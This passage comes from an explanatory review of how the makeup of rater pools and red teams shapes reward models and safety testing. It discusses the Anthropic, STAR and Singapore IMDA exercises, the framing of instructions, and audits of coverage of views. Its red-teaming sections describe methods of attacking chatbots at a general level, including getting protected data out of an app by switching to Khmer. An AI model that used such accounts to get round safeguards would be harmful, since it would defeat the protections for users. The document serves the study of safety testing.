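| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering work | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency | Translated | ShareGPT | 82.4% | 69.4% |

(WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots.)

The design doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because each group of raters judged different prompts. The General and STEM groups are the most similar, since they share a supplier, source and basic instructions. The STEM ratings did about as well as the General ratings with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. That might be because people with degrees give better ratings, or because a reward model learns more from a physics question than from a request for a poem.

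Simple comparisons between groups of raters can be misleading, as the software engineers' results show. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained on their ratings scored 54.8%, compared with 59.5% for the one trained on generalists' ratings. All the published scores in this category are multiples of 1/42, so it probably has 42 questions, which would mean the engineers' model got two fewer right. On RM-Bench's coding questions, the engineers' model scored higher, at 65.5% to 63.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did poorly overall on code because they had asked the engineers to also consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks measure only whether the code is correct. If so, the instructions affected the results more than the engineers' knowledge did.

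The multilingual raters' reward model probably did well on RM-Bench mainly because it was less easily swayed by length, rather than because of the raters' languages. When the worse of two answers was long and the better one short, it chose correctly 78.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a model trained on the other three groups' combined ratings. But when NVIDIA used each reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to only 69.8 with the multilingual raters' model and to 87.0 with the other. A developer comparing two pools of raters should therefore test the finished chatbot as well as the reward model.

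NVIDIA also filtered out some of the disagreement that might have been a reason to hire specialists. For each pair, it kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the rest, and it dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. If only one engineer in five spots a subtle bug, her rating is the one most likely to be discarded. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the filtering itself raises this figure.

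Raters also had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the tablet question would not have been in the reward model's training data even if every rater had been a pharmacist.

### Experts and lay raters on the same prompts

HelpSteer3 would have tested expertise directly if NVIDIA had given each coding prompt to both engineers and generalists and trained a reward model on each set of ratings. MultiPref, the dataset Jha analysed, already has both expert and lay ratings for every pair.

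The test would have to focus on the pairs on which the two pools disagree. Jha found that the pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the cases where each pool was unanimous. Suppose a reward model trained on experts' ratings matches the experts' choice on 65% of such pairs, and one trained on crowdworkers' ratings does so on 35%. The models would differ by 30 points on the disputed pairs but by less than 3 points over the whole set, where noise could easily hide the difference. Including some seed questions would show which model was right more often.

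Without such a comparison, the other evidence supports only a cautious guess. Training pulls a reward model's scores towards its raters' choices, but not necessarily on new prompts. The differences Ali and colleagues measured were small, but so were the differences between their groups' ratings. Nurses and generalists disagree much more about crushing tablets, so changing the pool could have a larger effect on that topic. However, the shortcuts in PRISM and Community Alignment suggest that some of the nurses' effect on the reward model may be limited to the prompts they rated. A developer that hires pharmacists should test the reward model on drugs that none of them rated.

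### Setting the jury after the ratings are in

A developer usually fixes each group's influence when it recruits the pool. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe a way to choose it afterwards. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then fills the seats of an imaginary jury, for example with six women and six men, and the system works out a verdict in four steps:

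1. It draws raters at random to fill the seats as specified.
2. It predicts each juror's rating of the new item.
3. It averages the jurors' ratings.
4. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

The repetition shows how much the verdict depends on who happened to be drawn. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ holds now and $p_k^*$ is the number it would hold afterwards, the system minimises

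$$\sum_k (p_k-p_k^*)^2$$

among juries of the same size that reach the opposite verdict. In the tablet case, a jury of eleven generalists and one nurse would choose the cheerful answer, and so would one with two nurses, but a third nurse would tip it towards the warning.

Gordon and colleagues tested the jury system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. A standard model that gives one prediction for everybody missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Using the raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. As in the work of Orlikowski and colleagues, knowing the individual helped much more than knowing the group. The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which the jury system reduced to 0.65.

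The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of twelve for a fictional platform. Compared with the original data, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Many moderators gave extra seats to the groups that the sample comments attacked. They were choosing by stakes but could specify only gender, race and political affiliation, so they had to use these as stand-ins for stakes.

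Their juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments compared with the standard model. Some of this change may come from the jury system's better predictions rather than from the new jurors. Running the same system with jury seats allotted in the data's original proportions would separate the two effects.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later compared jury learning with newer methods on five datasets. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on a toxicity dataset that also has 107,620 comments. Only 40% of the raters overlapped between training and testing on that dataset, compared with at least 85% on the others, and this may have hurt jury learning because it relies on data about individual raters. The paper's own method, which sends each rating through different parts of a network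 according to the rater's demographics, did best on the toxicity dataset. An ordinary language model beat that method on a dataset about chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little.

These tests all used ratings of single texts, not the comparisons that train a reward model. Jury learning has still influenced work on language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which explicitly model the ratings of varied people. PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice, so a developer could try jury learning on them.

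A simulated jury can't replace recruiting raters. The system can give more seats only to kinds of people already in the data, and its interface doesn't allow groups that are too small. It also predicts a nurse's verdict from her past ratings and those of similar raters. If none of them has rated an answer about slow-release tablets, a jury of twelve simulated nurses may well miss the danger.

### Choosing whom to ask

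Another approach is to send each question to the rater best able to answer it. In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), noted that the leading methods treated all feedback as if it came from one person. They added a measure of expertise, $\beta$, to the usual formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(r_A-r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true values of the two options, and $\beta$ depends on both the rater and the question. Suppose A is better by 2 points. A rater with a $\beta$ of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, one with a $\beta$ of 0.1 chooses it 55% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0 is guessing. A pharmacist might have a high $\beta$ on questions about drugs and a low one on questions about tenancy law.

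The researchers tested this with four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different part of the task. The teachers compared attempts by a program learning to balance a pole on a cart or to make a simulated figure walk. When the program asked a teacher at random, its average final score was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the most expertise on the question, the averages were 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs. The balancing scores varied so much that luck could explain the gain, but the walking gain is too large to be explained by luck.

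Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by having the program choose pairs of similar attempts for teachers to compare, since such pairs are more likely to fall within one teacher's expertise. The average score rose from 890 to 950 for walking but fell from 756 to 580 for balancing, perhaps because comparing similar attempts often provides little information.

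The simulation also left out the hardest part, which is working out how much each teacher knows. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program each teacher's level of expertise, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible with real people. HelpSteer3 later matched raters to questions by degrees and work experience, which is a cruder method. It can separate software engineers from generalists, but not an engineer who knows database security from one who doesn't.

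Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating expertise from how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions, or training a model of expertise alongside the reward model. The first method would catch raters who guess but not raters who are consistently wrong. A rater who believes any tablet is safe to crush, for example, will give the same answer every time. Seed questions would catch both kinds of rater if the developer knows the right answers.

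## Who finds which failures in red-team exercises

A red team's output is every failure that at least one member finds. Each failure counts once, whether one person or ten report it, so a member who finds only what colleagues have already found adds nothing. A pharmacist's finding therefore counts even if nobody else reports it, whereas when a developer trains a reward model, other people's ratings can outweigh the pharmacist's.

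### What one more member adds

Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that member $i$ finds failure $j$, and let $s_j$ be how much that failure matters. If members work independently, member $i$ raises the expected value of the team's findings by

$$V_i=\sum_j s_j\,p_{ij}\prod_{k\neq i}(1-p_{kj})$$

The product at the end is the miss formula for people who differ, the chance that everybody else on the team overlooks failure $j$.

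Suppose a chatbot has two equally serious failures. It sometimes insults users, which any tester has a 30% chance of discovering. It also tells people to crush slow-release tablets, which a pharmacist has a 50% chance of discovering and a generalist only 1%. Ten generalists will find the insults 97% of the time and the tablet advice about 10% of the time. Adding an eleventh generalist raises the expected number of failures found by about 0.02, while adding a pharmacist raises it by 0.46, about 26 times as much. But if the first ten testers were pharmacists instead, an eleventh pharmacist would add only about 0.01. So how much a tester adds depends on who else is on the team.

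Red-team exercises combine two jobs: finding odd outputs and judging whether they are failures. Judging is a rating task, so agreement between raters matters as it does in other rating tasks. The evidence on who should do the work is different for each job.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

One of the earliest large red-team exercises used a convenience sample. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, to make an AI assistant behave badly. The instructions were open-ended and encouraged creativity. About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts.

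This shows who did the most work, not who found the most failures. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more by working quickly, and some of them produced long runs of attempts by changing a word or two in a template. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each member was and found large differences, but they measured this by how harmful the assistant's replies were, not by whether anyone else had found the same problem. Anthropic knew who had made each attempt, so it could have measured $V_i$ fairly directly by removing one person's attempts at a time and counting the kinds of failure that disappeared.

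The exercise also cannot show whether people's backgrounds affected what they found, because Anthropic's demographic survey of the team was anonymous and the researchers could not connect the answers to anyone's attempts. Of the 115 people who replied, about two-thirds had a degree (twice the national share), 106 reported no disability, and only two were 65 or over.

The large crowd missed some types of failure. Nobody tried to make the assistant write harmful programs, though its training data included code as well as ordinary text. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a crowd with more domain experts might have tried. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also found types of failure that were missing from the crowd's attempts.

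Success was also hard to judge. Some crowdworkers asked about weapons or illegal drugs and then rated their own success, though nobody knew whether they understood enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. When three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attempts, their agreement with one another and with the original crowdworker was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. Models in which diverse groups solve problems well assume that everyone can recognise a solution, but these raters often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded.

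### STAR: matching the attackers and the judges

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and 286 people judged them. Most participants did both jobs, but nobody judged their own conversations. Judging took half of the 3,236 paid hours.

Software wrote the attackers' instructions by combining up to five settings, or parameters:

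- the safety rule that the attacker should try to make the chatbot break
- how hard to push
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the attacker chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The group could be a race, a gender or a combination such as Black women. People who choose their own settings tend to return to what they know. Drawing the settings at random instead spread the attempts fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough of them.

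Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders made the rest. Two raters then scored each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their scores. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group normally judged hate speech and stereotypes. If the two scores were at least two steps apart, a third rater with the same kind of background read both explanations and gave a score as arbitrator. The researchers kept all three scores. They also had outsiders judge some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, to see what difference matching the raters had made.

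| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Hate-speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 40–41% | Yes |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | No |

Matching raters to the group changed the verdicts on hate speech, but matching attackers made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. For the two rules together, the paper's text reports that group members flagged 45% of conversations and outsiders 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders. Since outsiders flagged about 41% under each rule separately, the gap is probably closer to 4 points than to 15.

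As with the identity pools that Goyal and colleagues compared, each set of raters objected more often to some kinds of failure, which the averages don't show. Group members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass without comment. A developer that wants a complete list of possible failures should investigate whatever either set of raters flagged, though some of these will be false alarms.

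Attackers' success rates don't show whether two groups found the same failures. If insiders and outsiders both succeed 27% of the time, but insiders do so with slurs that outsiders have never heard, a developer who drops the insiders will miss those failures and see no change in the rate. Weidinger and colleagues expected insiders to write attacks more like those of real abusers. That may well be true, but comparing success rates doesn't test it. Matching attackers to the targeted group is also hard on them, because it asks people to provoke abuse of their own group.

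Arbitration was useful mainly for explaining disagreements. Arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of picking a side. Some disputes turned out to be about the rule, for example whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype. A developer can rewrite an unclear rule, but can't tell from two differing numbers that the rule is unclear. The study gives examples of arbitrators reasoning carefully, but these don't show that their verdicts were more accurate.

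Weidinger and colleagues also compared what different exercises had covered by sorting nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 clusters by topic. The conversations came from three red-team exercises (STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023) and from ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, contained 44% of the users' conversations but less than 1% of those from the three exercises. Part of this gap doesn't reflect oversights by the red teams, since users may flag answers that are merely unhelpful, and STAR's attackers couldn't upload documents. Even so, all three exercises barely covered these topics, although they had recruited their teams in very different ways.

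### Recruiting specialists and communities

OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they know what a new model is likely to be able to do, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues describe scientists testing how well the o1 models could plan biological experiments and handle questions of laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". Asking "to whom" brings in stakes, although the people at risk need not do the testing. They also worry about the testers' own stakes, since testers with research or business interests can benefit from seeing a model early. They expect testers to need increasing knowledge, because a more capable model's dangerous answers are harder to recognise.

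Singapore's government has recruited red-teamers by region and language. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore in late 2024, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Most were experts in language, society or culture, not AI. The organisers started from a standard American list of biases, which has no category for caste. In workshops before the event, the experts listed the biases that mattered in their countries. India's team added caste, South Korea's added physical appearance, and Vietnam's pointed out that age bias there often works against the young.

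Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 failures that experts reported (60%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 reported in a later online round with 308 participants from seven countries (61%). So the experts were no more likely to be right about a failure, but the report doesn't show how many failures only the experts found. The online round may also have benefited from the experts' earlier workshops.

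Language made a bigger difference. Annotators accepted 49% of the experts' reports in English and 67% of those in regional languages. For biases specific to one country, the figures were 44% and 77%. IMDA warns that the testers' fluency may explain some of the gap. Even so, a team working only in English would have missed many of these failures.

The scoring rules only partly encouraged variety. A failure earned one to three points, and a team got ten extra points for every ten unique failures. It also got five extra points for every five failures of the same type, so the bonus per failure was the same for both. This suited IMDA, which wanted many examples for an automatic test. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second event, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, that tested whether apps leak private data. Its points depended on how often participants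 solved each challenge. If rare solutions earned more, as they normally do in such contests, the scoring came close to rewarding people for what they alone contributed. Language mattered here too. One participant took over an hour to get protected data from an app in English and got it immediately in Khmer.

Developers' own documents from 2026 are less specific about who the testers were. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators tested an early version in several domains, with a focus on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card mentions "expert humans and external testers", alongside more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for ways round the model's safeguards. Automated search makes people less useful when they find what a machine would have found anyway, but a caste expert or a pharmacist remains about as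 useful as before unless somebody has taught the machine what they know.

These well-publicised exercises may not be typical. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-team datasets. The researchers concluded that these practitioners overlooked who would use a model and in what context because of how they thought about risk, and they suggest bringing domain expertise into definitions of harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes most in-house red-teamers as having limited knowledge of language, society, history, law or ethics.

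### Does the wording matter as much as the team?

A developer can also change what a team finds by changing its instructions, which costs much less than recruiting. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each version to attack five models, and another AI model judged 20,812 of the results.

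| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't mention.

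The success rate was 7 points higher when instructions included examples and 3 points lower with STAR's matching of attackers, a difference no larger than chance would produce. These results don't establish that wording matters more than group membership. The 2026 study used the same AI model for every attacker, so it couldn't measure the effect of expertise. Whether its instructions included examples depended on which of the five exercises they came from, and those exercises also differed in other ways. Success rates also count repeated failures, so an attacker who copies a good example may succeed more often while finding the same failure every time.

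Instructions can probably replace specialists when a team hasn't thought to look for a failure, but not when it lacks the knowledge to recognize one. Anthropic's crowdworkers never asked for harmful code, and Ganguli and colleagues note that a line in the instructions might have changed that. PRISM's participants likewise changed their topics when the researchers asked for controversial ones. A line about medicines would lead more generalists to ask about tablets, but it wouldn't help them see what was wrong with a confident, friendly answer about crushing one unless the person who wrote the line already knew about slow-release coatings.

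Weidinger and colleagues suspect that specialists find it harder to use their expertise when instructions fix the settings for them, and suggest offering the settings as a starting point instead. A developer could test this by giving some specialists and some generalists open instructions and the rest detailed ones, then counting the distinct failures each of the four groups finds.

### When the company doesn't want to know

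The formula for $V_i$ assumes that the developer acts on whatever a member finds. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who worked on red teams or closely with them, and many described something different. Eleven said that testing started only after the software had been built, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found a fundamental flaw in a weather system, and its managers ordered the team to stop.

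Red teams also had low status. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns. Some testers had to work from a list of banned words, in one case four or five thousand. A pharmacist on such a team could report only the failures the list covered.

The strain of red-teaming affects who stays. At one company, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women. Ahmad and colleagues are particularly concerned about psychological harm to testers from marginalised groups, and recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent. A developer that recruits affected people for their insight but exhausts them will soon have a less varied team.

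These 17 accounts show that a developer can recruit an excellent team and still learn very little from it. They all come from one country, mostly from young men with little experience in the job, so they can't establish how common the problems are.

### Specialists who look in the same place

Ren and colleagues found some support for the objection that specialists look for problems where they expect them. One participant thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative, because they searched for faults in the training. At a company building a therapy chatbot, psychologists advised on the design, but users were confused or annoyed when an AI gave them the psychologists' standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but the psychologists had never seen patients receive them from a chatbot.

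The objection counts against teams made up of one kind of specialist. Suppose advice about giving tablets has two faults: it ignores slow-release coatings, and it assumes that a confused old man will sit still and swallow them. A pharmacist has a 50% chance of noticing the first fault and a 5% chance of noticing the second. For a family carer, the chances are reversed.

| Team of six | Finds the coating fault | Finds the home-care fault | Faults found on average |
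|---|---|---|---|
| Six pharmacists | 98% | 26% | 1.25 |
| Five pharmacists, one carer | 97% | 61% | 1.58 |
| Three of each | 89% | 89% | 1.79 |

Replacing one pharmacist with a carer achieves more than half of the possible gain and barely reduces coverage of the coating fault. The figures are invented, and the advantage would disappear if pharmacists noticed problems at home as well as carers do. None of the exercises above compared a mixed team with a specialist one, so the size of the real advantage is unknown.

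A mixed team keeps this advantage only if its members search separately before they compare notes, as experts do in the IDEA protocol. If the most senior pharmacist opens with a talk on coatings, the carer may look for coating problems too. Afterwards, the pharmacist can judge which of the failures the carer found are medically dangerous, and the carer can tell the pharmacist which warnings nobody at home could follow.

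## Auditing a pool for well-supported views that are missing

A developer can put pharmacists and carers on the same team and still miss something that neither group knows, and the developer can't detect that gap from the team's findings. Finding it requires an audit in which the auditor looks for views that are absent from the pool, then tests whether they are justified. Skipping the test would be risky because a view that only two people hold may be correct or mistaken.

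### Coverage and validity

An auditor can only say that something is missing by comparing the pool with a list of views, called a reference set. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two scores for this comparison. Let $O_H$ be the views in the reference set and $O_M$ the views that a model expresses. Then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

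where the bars mean "the number of". The same formulas work for a pool in place of a model. If the reference set has 20 views, and the pool has 15 views of which 12 are in the reference set, coverage is 60% and validity is 80%. An auditor needs both scores, because a pool could raise its coverage by including every claim on the internet, and only its validity would suffer.

Both scores depend on how finely the auditor divides the views. If the auditor splits one of the 12 shared views into three, coverage rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 64% (14 of 22), even though the pool has not changed.

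An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor counts topics or views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared AI-written reviews with human ones. The best combination of model and prompt covered 98% of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives people took on those topics. Likewise, several people in a pool may mention old men who can't swallow pills, even if nobody in the pool thinks it wrong to hide the pills in their food.

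### Measuring coverage with OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test of how many views an AI model's answers cover. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, most of them about values. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

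Participants' votes determine what counts as a view, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which views exist. Software sorts participants into groups that agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and chooses the number of groups that separates them most cleanly. Each group counts as one view, and a model's answer covers that view if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4.

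On gun control, the software found six views. An answer that represented only two, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2 out of 6, or 33%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a score that weights each view by its number of supporters, and the same answer would score 66% on it. An auditor looking for rare views should use the unweighted score, because leaving out a view with 2% support lowers the weighted score by only 2 points.

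The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, so a typical answer covered little more than a third of the views. Counting a view as covered if *any* of the eight answers represented it raised the score to only 0.69. The models often missed even the most popular view. Their average weighted score was 0.48, below the 0.52 they would have scored by representing only the largest group every time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. If so, some of the missing coverage comes from how the benchmark measures it.

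OvertonBench's reference set came from the same 1,208 people, and only about 60 of them answered each question. By the miss formula, there is a 30% chance that none of 60 people holds a view that 2% of the population holds. If one or two do hold it, the software may well put them in a larger group. The researchers also avoided questions that need specialist knowledge, and they used a definition of "reasonable" that includes any view with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". OvertonBench is good evidence that models leave out fairly common opinions, but a model could get a perfect score and still leave out every justified rare view.

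A high score also has drawbacks. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that OvertonBench always rewards adding another view, even though this may lower other groups' approval of the answer and make it harder to read. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the score to statements meant to unite lawmakers, warns that longer texts could inflate it. Length is less of a worry for a pool, because nobody has to read all of it.

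### Who writes the reference set

Other researchers have built their lists of views differently. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits what people wrote in ordinary discussions into separate claims. This can capture the views of people who would never join a survey panel, but not of those who never post. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used views that an AI model wrote and people later reviewed. They rewarded models during training for covering the listed views, and a trained model with 3 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter one by 37% on an automatic test. Reviewers can remove a bad entry from such a list but may not notice a view that the AI left out. Training on the list makes a model better at covering the views on it, but the score doesn't measure whether other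 views are missing.

The reference set should come partly from people outside the pool, because the pool will always cover 100% of a set compiled only from its own answers.

Some views that seem to be missing may be in the pool but absent from its summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed their lives. To identify minority opinions, it asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's, and it also used software to pick out about a tenth of the statements as unusual in meaning. Most of the AI models tested wrote summaries that represented both kinds of minority slightly worse than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

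The two methods of finding minority views mostly picked different people. On tariffs, the published figures imply that about 200 people were on one list or the other and only about 18 were on both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One participant felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, although many others gave similar answers. Another used AI for help with brewing kombucha, which was unusual, but didn't think of this as a minority view. An auditor who wants rare views should read both lists.

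### How many reasons are still to come

Suppose an auditor asks 200 people for one reason each for or against crushing a parent's tablets. Many give the same reasons, but 18 of the 200 answers are reasons that nobody else gave. The auditor can use these 18 to estimate how much the pool is still missing. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $N$ is the number of reasons collected and $N_1$ the number that occur exactly once, then

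$$P(\text{next reason is new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{18}{200}=9\%$$

This works because the 200 answers could have arrived in any order. If we picked one at random to come last, its reason would be new only when nobody else gave it, which is true of 18 of the 200 answers. The 201st answer should be new about as often.

The 9% is the chance that the next answer gives a new reason, not the share of all reasons that are missing. The missing reasons could be five that are each fairly common, or five hundred that almost nobody holds. The estimate also depends on how the auditor sorts the answers. An auditor who treats "ask a pharmacist first" and "ring the chemist" as two reasons will find more reasons that occur only once. The estimate also requires written reasons rather than clicks on A or B.

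More seriously, the estimate applies only if the next answers come from the same kinds of people as the first 200. If a pool of hospital pharmacists all repeated the same ten reasons, the estimate would be close to zero, no matter how much carers could have added. An auditor can use Good-Turing to decide when to stop asking people in the sampling frame, but it gives no information about people outside it.

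To reach people outside the pool, the auditor can ask every member who else the chatbot's answer affects and who would disagree with them about it. This borrows EFSA's snowballing and its search for counter-experts. The carers might mention night staff in care homes, or people who take their medicine through a feeding tube. Asking for situations as well as names helps the search reach beyond one network. The auditor can also apply the Good-Turing estimate to the situations. If many come up only once, it is worth asking more people.

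This still leaves out groups that no member has thought of. Complaints and helpline records may reveal some of these groups, because they come from people who made contact without being recruited. Weidinger and colleagues found two neglected topics in a similar way, by comparing red-team exercises with conversations that users had flagged.

### A guarantee for large enough groups

A developer may collect a hundred views and have room for only ten, for example in a list of principles. Choosing the ten most popular can shut out a large minority. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give the example of 60 people who all approve the same ten items and 40 who all approve a different ten. The ten most popular items all come from the first list, so 40% of people approve none of the items chosen.

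Justified representation prevents this. Suppose $n$ people each approve some items and the developer chooses $k$ items. Any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same item must be represented among the chosen items. In the example, $n/k$ is 10, so the 40 people can't be left out completely. The approvals show which people agree, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's age, sex or party.

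Revel and colleagues tested this on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on other people's. The comments covered ten questions and came from two sessions of about 300 people each. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments, so the guarantee applied to groups of about 38 or more. They ranked the comments in three ways, with and without the guarantee, and counted a person as unrepresented who approved none of the eight.

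| How the comments were ranked | Unrepresented without the guarantee | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: most approvals overall | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% |
| A classifier for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% |

Under engagement ranking, the guarantee reduced the chosen comments' total approvals by only about 5%, and at most two of the eight comments were needed to meet it. But participants had voted on only a few comments each, so the results rely on Remesh's predictions of how they would have voted on the rest. The people an auditor cares about most, those with unusual combinations of opinions, are probably the hardest to predict, so the figures are least certain for them.

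Justified representation doesn't protect very rare views. With 1,000 people and ten chosen items, it covers only groups of at least 100. The developer would have to choose 50 items to cover a view held by 20 people. Even for a group of 100, the guarantee is weak, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge. It is met if one member approves one chosen item, which need not be the item the whole group shares. In practice the results are usually better than this minimum, as they were on Remesh.

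### Asking the same person twice

After finding a missing view, the auditor tests it. Looking up the answer and the "surprisingly popular" method work only for questions of fact. The auditor can still test a view about values by questioning its holder again, asking whether they still stand by their reasons, and checking whether those reasons survive objections. These tests can show that somebody holds the view and can defend it, but not that it is right. Each can also remove a sincere minority by mistake.

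The simplest check is to ask the same question again. A person who has no opinion, or who clicked on the wrong answer, often answers differently the next time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found inconsistent scores in PRISM, where some participants had scored the same exchange more than once. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

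A single rare view is unlikely to be an accident if the rater gives the same answer when asked a few more times. A rater who picks at random between two answers will repeat the original choice three times in a row only one time in eight. But repeating the question won't identify a rater who is consistently wrong. It can also count against someone who has learned something since the first answer, or who is torn between two good reasons. An auditor should ask people why they changed their answer before dropping them.

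Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The filter compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random selections of that rater's scores. It did not check whether raters gave the same answer to a repeated question.

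Filtering raters by how consistent their scores are is a poor test for experts. A pharmacist might give one question about crushing tablets a 5 and the next a 95, because only the second is about a slow-release tablet. The filter would mark her as inconsistent and a generalist who gave both questions a 50 as reliable.

Much of the change in verdicts may also come from using a different set of voters, regardless of their consistency. The researchers simulated votes by five raters at a time. Compared with votes by the whole pool, the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

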